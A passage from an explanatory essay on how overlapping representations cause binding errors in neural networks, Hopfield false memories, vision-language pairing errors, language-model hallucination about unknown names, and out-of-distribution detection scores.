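But letter units can't solve the binding problem by themselves. "Ban" and "cop" activate the same letter units as "bop" and "can". In a list of seven random words, about five different letters occur in each of the three positions, which allows about 140 combinations. By this rough estimate, about 40 words in the vocabulary fit the letters but are not in the list. This may be one reason accuracy was only about 20 per cent for lists of seven words from the large vocabulary.

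### Are selective units necessary?

Martin could not replicate the result. His networks failed to learn the task with the original training settings, so he searched for settings that worked. In his first experiment, the most selective unit had a gap of only 0.26. In a second experiment, closer to the original, the largest gap was 0.47. Longer lists did not produce more selective units in either experiment.

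He then used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have gates that control what a unit keeps and discards. These networks learned the hardest condition almost perfectly, again without selective units.

| Networks (lists of seven from 300 words) | Accuracy | Letter-selective units above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | about 20% | 28 |
| Martin, simple recurrent units | 36% | 0 |
| Martin, LSTM units | 98% | 0 |

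So a network can hold seven words at once without units that are selective by this measure. However, Martin measured each LSTM unit's output, not its internal memory, where more selective codes could exist.

Martin also examined networks before training. With the large random starting weights that the original study used, one unit already had a gap of 0.498. Chance may therefore have helped produce some of the original selective units, especially with the small vocabulary. It would not explain why the number of selective units grew with list length, because list length made no difference in the untrained networks.

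Training networks on one item at a time also tests the explanation, because it removes the need to hold several at once. Vankov and Bowers (2017) did this with random patterns in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* and found no selective units, even with a threshold of 0.3. But a network that learned to sort photographs of faces into categories did develop selective units. Holding several items at once is therefore not the only possible cause of such units, and Vankov and Bowers write that the exact conditions are not yet well understood.

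### When an unfamiliar word has a familiar blend

A follow-up experiment is more relevant to unseen inputs. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained networks to recall lists of up to nine words in order, then tested them on words they had not been trained on. Networks with a 300-word vocabulary recalled the new words very well. Those with a 30-word vocabulary recalled familiar lists but did very badly on new words.

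The small vocabulary was only part of the problem. When the same kind of network learned the same 30 words one at a time, it got 81 per cent of new words right. Having to hold several words at once therefore seems to have made it worse at new words.

Bowers and colleagues explain this with an idea from Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, whose model was the basis for theirs. If a blend of patterns is ambiguous, the network can select the combination that was most likely in training. This works for familiar lists, but it favours a familiar word even when the input contained a new one. The network would then make the same kind of error as with the blue banana.

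In this experiment, selective units appeared only in networks that had learned lists from the large vocabulary. One such network had 33 units that counted as selective under a lower threshold of 0.1. The experimenters removed these units one at a time and tested the network on single words. Excluding the four units that responded to everything except their letter, removing a unit made the network fail on about a quarter of the words with its letter and almost none of the others. The effect ranged from no failures for some units to complete failure for another. Martin takes the partial losses as evidence that other units also helped to represent the letter.

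### False memories in a Hopfield network

Networks that store whole patterns can produce a different kind of false combination. A Hopfield network is an associative memory, which means that it can restore a complete pattern from a damaged or partial one. It has $N$ units, each with the value 1 or −1. To store patterns $\xi^1, \xi^2, \dots$, one sets the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu .$$

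During recall, each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values until no unit changes.

Suppose a large network stores three random patterns, and a majority pattern gives each unit the value it has in at least two of them. The majority pattern differs from any one stored pattern only where the other two both disagree with that one, which happens in about a quarter of the units. It therefore agrees with each stored pattern in about 75 per cent of units.

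To see whether the network would stay in this state, we need the weighted sum that each unit receives. In a large network, it is

$$\sum_\mu m_\mu\,\xi_i^\mu, \qquad m_\mu = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5,$$

where $m_\mu$ is the share of units that agree with pattern $\mu$ minus the share that disagree. The sum is half of $\xi_i^1+\xi_i^2+\xi_i^3$, and its sign is the majority value that the unit already has. So no unit changes. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky analysed such mixture states in 1985.

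The network's only sign of successful recall is that its units have stopped changing. They also stop changing at the majority pattern, which was never stored, so that pattern counts as a false memory. Detecting the error would require a list of the stored patterns, which the network doesn't have.

This error doesn't require much overlap either, since it occurs even with random patterns, which are nearly at right angles to one another in a large network. As with the red square, each part is genuine. Every unit has a value that it also has in at least two of three stored patterns, but no stored pattern has the whole combination. There are many such combinations, since ten stored patterns contain 120 sets of three.

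A mixture is less stable than a stored pattern. The standard measure of stability is the network's energy, $-\tfrac{N}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$, which never rises during recall if the units update one at a time. The energy is $-0.5N$ for a stored pattern and $-0.375N$ for the mixture, so random errors during recall should dislodge the network from a mixture more easily.

An equal blend of two stored patterns has no majority value wherever the two disagree. If a network starts from such a blend, with the ties settled at random, a slight imbalance toward one pattern can lead it to that pattern. But a third stored pattern can also tip the ties, even though it was not part of the blend. The network then settles on a state that takes the majority value of all three patterns at each position.

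### Marking which property belongs to which object

To avoid wrong pairings, a network has to store something besides the list of properties. Tensor products do this by multiplying the vectors for an object's properties before adding up the objects. Let red be (1, 0) and green (0, 1), and let circle be (1, 0) and square (0, 1) in a separate space. Multiplying each entry of the colour by each entry of the shape gives a small table for each object, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The two scenes then have different sums:

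$$\text{red circle} + \text{green square} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{green circle} + \text{red square} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

To find the colour of the circle, multiply the table by the vector for "circle":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \text{red}.$$

For the other scene, the same calculation gives (0, 1), which is green.

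The disadvantage is that tensor products need more numbers: 30 for six colours and five shapes, compared with 11 if the layer stores only their sum. Adding five positions raises these figures to 150 and 16. Overlap between directions also still matters. If any two colours overlap by 0.3, and so do any two shapes, then "red circle" and "green square" overlap by only 0.09, the product of the two, but "red circle" and "red square" still overlap by 0.3.

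A network doesn't always need a separate unit for every combination of properties. With three colours and three shapes, one extra unit is enough to tell which colour goes with which shape for any two objects that differ in both. The unit responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Any two colours and two shapes can be paired in two ways, and exactly one of those pairings activates the unit. Like neurons with mixed selectivity, the unit responds to several unrelated things, which is why it helps with binding.

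Vector symbolic architectures, the subject of the survey by Kleyko and colleagues, keep the width fixed. In one version, every property is a long random list of 1s and −1s, and one binds two properties by multiplying their lists entry by entry. The code for the first scene is

$$h = \text{red}\circ\text{circle} + \text{green}\circ\text{square}.$$

Multiplying $h$ by "circle" cancels the "circle" bound to "red", because $1\times1$ and $(-1)\times(-1)$ are both 1. The result is "red" plus the product of green, square and circle, which looks like random noise. If the vectors have 1,000 entries, comparing this result with "red" gives 1 and comparing it with any other colour gives about 0, each with a typical error of a few hundredths. If the scene contains 50 other objects, the typical error rises to about 0.22. So this method solves the binding problem but introduces interference, which again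 increases with the number of active items.

The other remedy is to give each object its own slot. A layer with two slots can store red and circle in one and green and square in the other. A network with a fixed number of slots runs out in a crowded scene, and it has to separate the objects before it can fill the slots. Vision transformers do something similar by keeping one activation vector for each patch of the image. If a patch contains only the red circle, its colour and shape stay together, but later layers can lose the pairing when they mix information between patches or compress the whole image into one vector.

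### Pairing errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process images together with text, may describe things that aren't in the picture for reasons other than a failure to bind properties to the right objects. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* separates reports of absent objects from reports that give a real object the wrong colour, size or texture. A model can invent an object even if it assigns every property correctly, so a high overall error rate is not evidence of a binding problem.

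*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) tested binding more directly by varying how easily features could be swapped. Models described scenes of simple objects, and the experimenters counted the changes needed to correct each description. They also counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a red circle, a red square and a green circle form a triplet, and swapping features among them can produce a green square that isn't in the scene.

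Errors were most frequent in scenes with the most triplets, for both flat and three-dimensional objects. Text-to-image models, which draw a scene from a description, showed the same pattern. This pattern would be expected if wrong pairings cause the errors. But objects that share features also look more alike, so general confusion between similar objects could contribute.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, investigated whether shared neurons cause these errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Many vision-language models use its image encoder. They made 500 pictures with one to five coloured shapes each, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 features occurred in them. The neuron's affinity for a feature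 was that feature's share of the total count. They kept the 1,000 neurons whose affinities were most concentrated on a few features. One of these responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

For each pair of features, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues calculated a superposition score from the affinities of these neurons and compared it with how well CLIP's final image vectors separated the two features. Pairs with higher scores tended to have average vectors that were closer together, and their images were more often nearer to the average of the wrong feature. The researchers call this correlation weak and give no coefficient. They did not change any neuron's activity to see whether the errors changed, so the experiment can't establish that superposition causes them. It also didn't measure wrong pairings, such as giving a circle the square's colour, which is a different error from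 confusing circles with squares.

The score itself is also a problem. For features $f_1$ and $f_2$, it is

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_i \frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_j a^{(i)}_{f_j}},$$

where $a^{(i)}_{f}$ is the affinity of neuron $i$ for feature $f$. Each neuron's affinities add up to 1, so the denominator has no effect, and $S$ is just the total affinity for one feature plus the total affinity for the other. If 500 neurons respond only to circles and 500 only to squares, $S$ is 1,000. If all 1,000 neurons respond equally to both, $S$ is also 1,000. The score therefore can't distinguish shared neurons from separate ones, and the correlation is hardly evidence that sharing harms binding.

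The same paper illustrates the binding problem more directly, though with only one example. The experimenters gave CLIP a picture of a green circle and a red square with the text "a green square", mapped which parts of the picture contributed to the match, and found that both shapes did.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, trace the errors to a different source, failures of the mechanism that binds features together. They find that vision-language models bind features with a spatial index, a label for an object's position that does not depend on the object's appearance. If "red" and "circle" carry the same label, the model can use it to find one from the other. This resembles the remedy of giving each object its own place. On their account, a model whose index fails could detect every colour and shape correctly and still pair them wrongly, as in the four-dimensional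 example.

Counting also depends on keeping objects separate. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on artificial scenes with 10 to 20 copies of the target object and found their counting very unreliable. The table shows the percentage of correct counts the models usually gave, and the percentage they gave with added visual structure in the image and a prompt specific to counting.

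| Model | Flat scenes, before | Flat scenes, after | 3D scenes, before | 3D scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.5 | 10.7 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 4 | 6.3 | 19.1 | 14.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.8 | 40.8 | 8.5 | 26.7 |

The gains suggest that the models had some of the information needed for counting but did not use it without help, which would be consistent with a weak spatial index. But counting tests binding only indirectly, because a model can miss an object or count it twice without assigning any property to the wrong object. Even with the method, every model miscounted the objects in most scenes.

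These scores compare two ways of using the same four models, which newer models have since replaced. They therefore don't show whether current models have improved at counting or at pairing properties. Testing that would require giving old and new models the same scenes and scoring wrong pairings separately from missed and invented objects.

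## Do language models falsely recognise unknown names in this way?

A language model makes a similar error when it treats an unfamiliar name as familiar and generates made-up details about it. The name is usually a new combination of familiar parts. Researchers call these details hallucinations, a term that also covers many other false statements by language models.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer has an activation vector for each token. The vector for the last token of a name can contain information about the whole name, so it is a sensible place to look for signs that the model recognises the name.

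In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The model did not know him by their criterion, but it answered "Berlin, Germany".

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had to complete facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess a fact correctly, or have learned only facts about a city that the test didn't cover.

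They then used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that separate the two groups. The score of a latent is

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group whose last token activates the latent. A latent that is active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. The experimenters calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent whose lowest score was the highest. This "known entity" latent therefore had to work for all four types. They chose an "unknown entity" latent in the same way, with the sign reversed.

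The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These are chosen examples, but they suggest that the model does not recognise a name just because it closely resembles a famous one.

The experimenters also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

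| Share of the songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| the unknown latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The table doesn't give a clean rate of false recognition. The known latent can be active on a song the model cannot have encountered because the new song shares its title with an old one, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may occur in the training data. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 per cent of the songs activated neither latent.

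The latents might also just respond to how predictable the text is, since "Jordan" is easier to predict after "Michael" than "Batkin" is. But on ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the token's probability was never above 0.07.

### Steering refusals and inventions

To find out whether these latents affect the model's answers, the experimenters added a latent's direction $d$ to the activation vector:

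$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d .$$

They set $\alpha$ between 400 and 550 for the Gemma models, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the original one. They then asked the chat version of each model 100 questions about unknown names.

Adding the unknown direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, while adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one case, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the experimenters added the known direction. Refusals fell sharply when the experimenters changed every weight matrix that writes into the activation vector so that none could write along the unknown direction.

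The effects were weaker in the other two models, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known direction did not reduce refusals. There is therefore stronger evidence that the unknown direction promotes refusal than that the known direction causes models to invent answers.

Such large additions can also disrupt the model in other ways. As the experimenters increased $\alpha$ for the question about Barnhorst, the model stopped naming Germany and declined to answer. But at a strength of 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to Barnhart.

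Ferrando and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Early heads combine the information from a name's tokens in its last token, and later heads extract facts from that token. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two later heads in Gemma 2 2B promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

The fact-fetching heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known direction increased it even to an unknown one. A false "known" signal could therefore make these heads fetch facts from a vector that contains none about the person.

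To check whether adding any large vector would have the same effect, the experimenters compared each direction with ten random latents. The known direction increased attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven in Llama. The unknown direction reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown latent in that model reduced it significantly more than nine.

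### Declining by default

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024, and describes how the model declines to answer questions about unknown people.

When the researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". In its training text, a sentence like this usually continues with the name of a sport, so the model has to guess one. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model replied that it could not find a record of him.

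The researchers traced this reply with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raise or lower which others on one prompt. It suggests the following steps:

1. Features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. The tokens of the name and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which further raise the "can't answer" features.
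3. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The model therefore declines by default, unless features that indicate recognition suppress that response.

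The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Activating the known features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. Most changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

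They also traced an error that arose without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Strongly inhibiting these features made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy, while activating them made it invent one by Batson.

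If the known features represent a familiar person, their activation in the Karpathy case was correct, because the model does have information about him. It was false if they represent a question the model can answer. Either way, the researchers did not measure whether overlapping directions had raised the features' activity.

### Where interference could enter

If the directions for names overlap, a language model can have features for more names than it has dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model needs features for countless people, places and things. The Wikidata sample alone contains more than eight times as many names as Llama 3.1 8B has dimensions (4,096), although a model need not have a separate feature for each name.

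Overlap could lead to an invented fact in two ways. The features of an unknown name could overlap with the general direction for known entities. That would switch off the refusal, and the model would then choose any answer that fits the question. Or they could overlap with the features of one person, such as Michael Jordan. Jordan's features would then activate the known-entity features as usual, and the model would credit the unknown person with his sport. The seemingly random sports in the Batkin experiment resemble the first case, but there the researchers, rather than overlap, activated the known-entity features.

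A simple calculation shows how small overlaps could have a large effect. Suppose that the activity of the "can't answer" features is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2k),$$

where $k$ is the readout for "known entity". If an unknown name activates one feature that overlaps with this direction by 0.15, the activity falls from 1 to 0.7, and the model still declines. Four such features bring $k$ to 0.6, which reduces the activity to zero. The model then answers, although none of the four features means that it knows the person.

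### How to test for overlap

The first step would be to take the readout $v_K \cdot h$, where $v_K$ is the direction for "known entity", and use the interference formula to split it into the feature's true strength and the interference from other features. Real familiarity also produces a large readout, so the experimenter has to show that most of the readout for an unknown name comes from interference.

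Next, the overlaps should predict which names cause the error. An experimenter could make up new names, calculate the interference for each, and predict which will activate the known features and lead the model to invent facts. These predictions would have to be more accurate than ones based on how common the parts of a name are or how similar it is to a famous name.

The last step would be to subtract the interference and check whether the model stops inventing answers. The table shows how this would affect three hypothetical names if the model answers whenever the readout is at least 0.5.

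| Name | True strength | Interference | Readout | Readout after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Partly familiar | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The unknown and the partly familiar name have the same readout at first, but only the unknown one falls below the threshold.

In this test, the overlaps fix the size of the subtraction in advance, and the model must still recognise famous names afterwards. Pushing the activation vector away from $v_K$ until the model declines to answer wouldn't be enough, because that could stop it from making up an answer whatever the cause. The test also depends on knowing the model's features, and sparse autoencoders supply only candidates for these.

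Even if interference is the cause, a subtraction in one layer might fail. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a direction that distinguished hallucinations from correct output with about 80 per cent accuracy. Removing it from the activation vector did not prevent hallucinations, because later layers restored the signal. A remedy might be to change the weights of all later layers, as Ferrando and colleagues did for the unknown direction, but to remove only the overlap.

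### The closest experiments so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run any of these three tests on unknown names, though the literature is large and one could have gone unnoticed.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, come closest to addressing this question, but they studied the opposite situation, in which learning about new names damages what a model knows about old ones. They further trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on questions whose answers the models already knew and questions whose answers they did not. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training contained only facts the model already knew.

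They then varied the names in the new facts, using some that looked real, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others that were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena is in Greece made the model give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. The damage grew sharply with the number of new facts when the names looked real, but random codes caused almost none, even after a million new facts.

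This is good evidence against an explanation based on storage space alone, because a million facts about codes also take up space. It is also evidence against the idea that the model simply learned to answer every question, since both kinds of training reward answering. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when their internal representations overlap. But this interference occurs while training changes the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap causes false recognition, which happens when a model with fixed weights reads a new name.

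The random estimate for wide layers left open how many features unfamiliar inputs activate. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) scrambled images and texts and counted the active latents in a vision model and a small language model. The more thoroughly they scrambled the input, the more latents became active, especially in the middle layers. Under the random estimate, doubling the number of active features would increase the standard deviation of the interference by about 41 per cent. However, an ordinary sentence with an unknown name is far less disordered than scrambled text, and Suresh and colleagues did not measure how the feature directions overlap.

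They also gave the vision model images of pure noise. Some of the directions they found in its activations corresponded to recognisable kinds of objects, and adding some of these directions to the activations of unrelated photographs made the model classify those photographs as the corresponding objects. So a meaningful feature can be active when the input contains nothing meaningful, but this could have causes other than overlap.

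*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5 that respond to particular entities. Reversing such a neuron's output makes the model much worse at recalling facts about its entity but hardly affects recall about others. Activating the neuron at a placeholder word can restore access to these facts. Such neurons might help test whether a model confuses an unknown name with a particular famous person. If the name activated that person's neuron, an experimenter could suppress the neuron and see whether the invented facts disappear. Their disappearance would show that the model had confused the name with that person, but the experimenter would still have to show that overlap between the names caused the confusion.

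Associative memory theory makes such confusion plausible. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) compares hallucinations to the false memories that form when stored patterns interfere, as in a Hopfield network. However, the comparison requires a known list of stored facts and an energy function, and a language model doesn't come with either.

### Partial familiarity

A model may have encountered a name often enough to recognise it, but not often enough to learn the fact in question. This explanation fits the Karpathy case well and does not require interference.

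However, general fame predicts such errors poorly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports on 2,925 questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. With one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2 per cent in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a scientist and a particular institution, award or field, which can override the condition in the question.

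Testing made-up names is one way to distinguish partial familiarity from interference. If a name never occurs in the training data, the model cannot be familiar with it as a whole, so something else must explain an active known feature. For real names, partial familiarity predicts that the known readout should rise with the number of times the name occurred in training. If interference is the cause, two equally rare names can have very different readouts, depending on which other features theirs overlap with.

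It also helps to know whether the model has the fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rephrase a question without adding information and see whether the model ever answers correctly. If it does, the fact was accessible and the model misapplied it in its first answer. If the model neither answers correctly nor expresses doubt for any version, they classify the error as a confabulation, which probably means that the fact is missing or inaccessible. About ten rephrasings are usually enough to classify the errors. An invented fact about a made-up person can never be a misapplied fact of the first kind, but the test doesn't show why the model failed to decline.

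### Training that rewards guessing

A model can also invent a fact without recognising the name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that false statements arise naturally when a model learns to predict text, and that they persist because most evaluations reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. If the test deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.125 points on average, and declining would be better.

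On this account, the model can invent an answer while the known features stay inactive. If experimenters find that pattern, neither false recognition nor interference with the known direction is the cause.

A confident tone does not show that a model recognises a name either. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They compared the expressed doubt with the model's actual uncertainty, which they estimated by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of the answers varied. The two were only moderately correlated, so a model can sound certain when it is guessing.

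Asking the same question repeatedly could also help distinguish guessing from confusion with a particular person. A model that mistakes an unknown player for Michael Jordan should keep answering "basketball", while a model that is guessing should name several sports. This works only if the question leaves several answers open, because a model can also guess the most common sport every time. If interference only switches off the model's refusal to answer, the answers may vary as much as they do with guessing.

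### Names built from common parts

Parts of a name can suggest an answer even if the whole name is new. "Barnhorst" looks like a German surname, which may be why the model gave Berlin as his birthplace. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes many hallucinations to such learned associations between parts of the input and parts of the answer. For example, mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

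This explanation is the hardest to separate from interference, because a learned association can itself consist of overlapping directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that features often overlap because their meanings are related, and that this overlap helps a model generalise. Similarly, in the small network trained on Wikipedia, "December" added to the readout for "Christmas". If the features of a German surname overlap with "Germany", the model may be using a real regularity in its data, even if the answer is wrong for this person.

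Changing one part of the name at a time would show which part produces the answer, but not whether the link comes from associations in the data or from unrelated features overlapping for lack of space. Training several small language models on the same text, with different widths and random starting weights, could help separate these causes. If associations in the data cause the false recognition, mostly the same names should trigger it in every model. If overlap causes it, wider models should make fewer such errors, and models with different starting weights should often misrecognise different names. The prediction about starting weights is less certain, because in the toy experiments on adversarial attacks, networks arranged their features in nearly the same way when the data contained strong correlations.

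## Can a network's overall activation reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

Attributing an error to interference requires knowing the directions of the features involved, which can only be estimated in a trained network. A less ambitious aim is to detect when an activation vector as a whole looks unusual. An out-of-distribution detector computes a single number from the vector, or from the class scores derived from it, and flags the input if that number passes a threshold. The detectors below work on a network that has already been trained and don't need a dictionary of features.

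### Five ways to score an activation

The simplest detector flags an input if its highest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made this the standard baseline. It also warned that the probability is misleading on its own, because networks also give high probabilities when their answer is wrong or the input is unfamiliar. The score is useful only if it is usually higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

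The softmax discards the overall level of the class scores. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) keeps it by using the energy,

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E .$$

The softmax gives scores of 4, 1 and 0 the same probabilities as scores of −6, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −4.1 and the second has an energy of 5.9. An input with a high energy is classed as unfamiliar. In an example from the paper, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had similar softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

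Other detectors look at the activation vector $h$ before the network reduces it to class scores. One measures how far $h$ is from the average vector $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$D^2(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how training vectors scatter around their class averages, so a deviation counts more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. A deviation of 0.2 is four standard deviations if the usual spread is 0.05, but less than half of one if it is 0.5. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes this distance in every layer and combines the results with learned weights.

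The Mahalanobis distance treats every class as a single cloud of the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids that assumption by storing the training vectors and measuring the distance to the $k$-th nearest of them:

$$r_k = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert .$$

Because this method first scales every vector to length one, it compares only directions.

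The last type starts from the observation that the activation vectors of familiar inputs vary mostly within a subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the layer. *ViM* (2022) shifts the origin so that the class scores need no bias, then splits each vector into a part inside this main subspace and a remainder outside it, the residual $r$. It converts the length of the residual into the score of an additional, "virtual" class:

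$$z_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{ViM} = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the average highest class score on familiar inputs divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual class on the same scale as the real ones. According to *In or Out?* (2023), the main subspace has 1,000 dimensions when the layer has 2,048 or more. The residual contains information that is lost when the network computes its class scores (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025).

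### How the scores respond to a blend

A blended activation can have an ordinary length and direction, or one of the two can be unusual. The pentagon example shows which detectors would flag such activations. Suppose the pentagon's five directions lie in the plane of a layer's first two neurons, a third neuron hardly varies on familiar inputs, and the class scores are ten times the readouts. Each familiar input contains one feature at about full strength, with a scatter of 0.1 in every direction. The table gives the scores for a wheel, for the cat at a window at three strengths, and for an unknown object that also activates the third neuron.

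| Input | Activation vector | Highest probability | Energy | Distance from the "wheel" average, in standard deviations | Distance after scaling to length one | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0, 0) | 99.8% | −10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and window, strength 1 | (0.62, 0, 0) | 97.3% | −6.2 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and window, strength 1.62 | (1, 0, 0) | 99.8% | −10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
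| Fur and window, strength 3 | (1.85, 0, 0) | above 99.9% | −18.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown object | (1, 0, 0.5) | 99.8% | −10.0 | 5.0 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

At strength 1, the blend is shorter than a normal wheel vector. Its energy is well above the usual value of about −10, and fewer than one familiar input in 400 is as far from its class average. Both detectors can therefore flag the picture, but they would also flag a faint wheel of strength 0.62, which has the same vector. The nearest-neighbour and ViM scores cannot flag the blend, because it points in exactly the same direction as a wheel and lies in the main plane.

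At strength 1.62, the blend is identical to a wheel, and no function of this vector can separate the two.

At strength 3, the vector is too long. The Mahalanobis distance detects this because it increases when a vector is either too short or too long. The energy, however, falls to −18.5, which makes the blend look more familiar than a real wheel. Energy therefore has the same weakness as the softmax probability on scaled-up inputs.

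The unknown object's activation has an odd direction. Its class scores match those of a wheel, so the softmax and energy scores don't detect it, but the other three detection scores are unusual. With $\alpha$ at about 125, a residual of 0.5 gives the virtual class a score of 63, far above the 10 for "wheel".

In a wide layer, these detectors are better suited to inputs that activate many features than to inputs with a few features that happen to overlap badly. Under the random estimate for 512 dimensions, going from five active features to twenty makes false activations far more common and doubles the vector's typical length, from 2.2 to 4.5. A check on length would therefore catch many of the riskiest inputs. But five features whose overlaps add up on a sixth can still produce a vector of ordinary length, because the detectors summarise the whole vector and the false activation affects only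 one readout out of thousands.

ViM also depends on familiar inputs having little activation along some directions. If a layer in superposition spreads its features evenly over all its dimensions, familiar inputs will have large residuals too, and the score will separate them less well from unfamiliar ones.

### Measuring a detector

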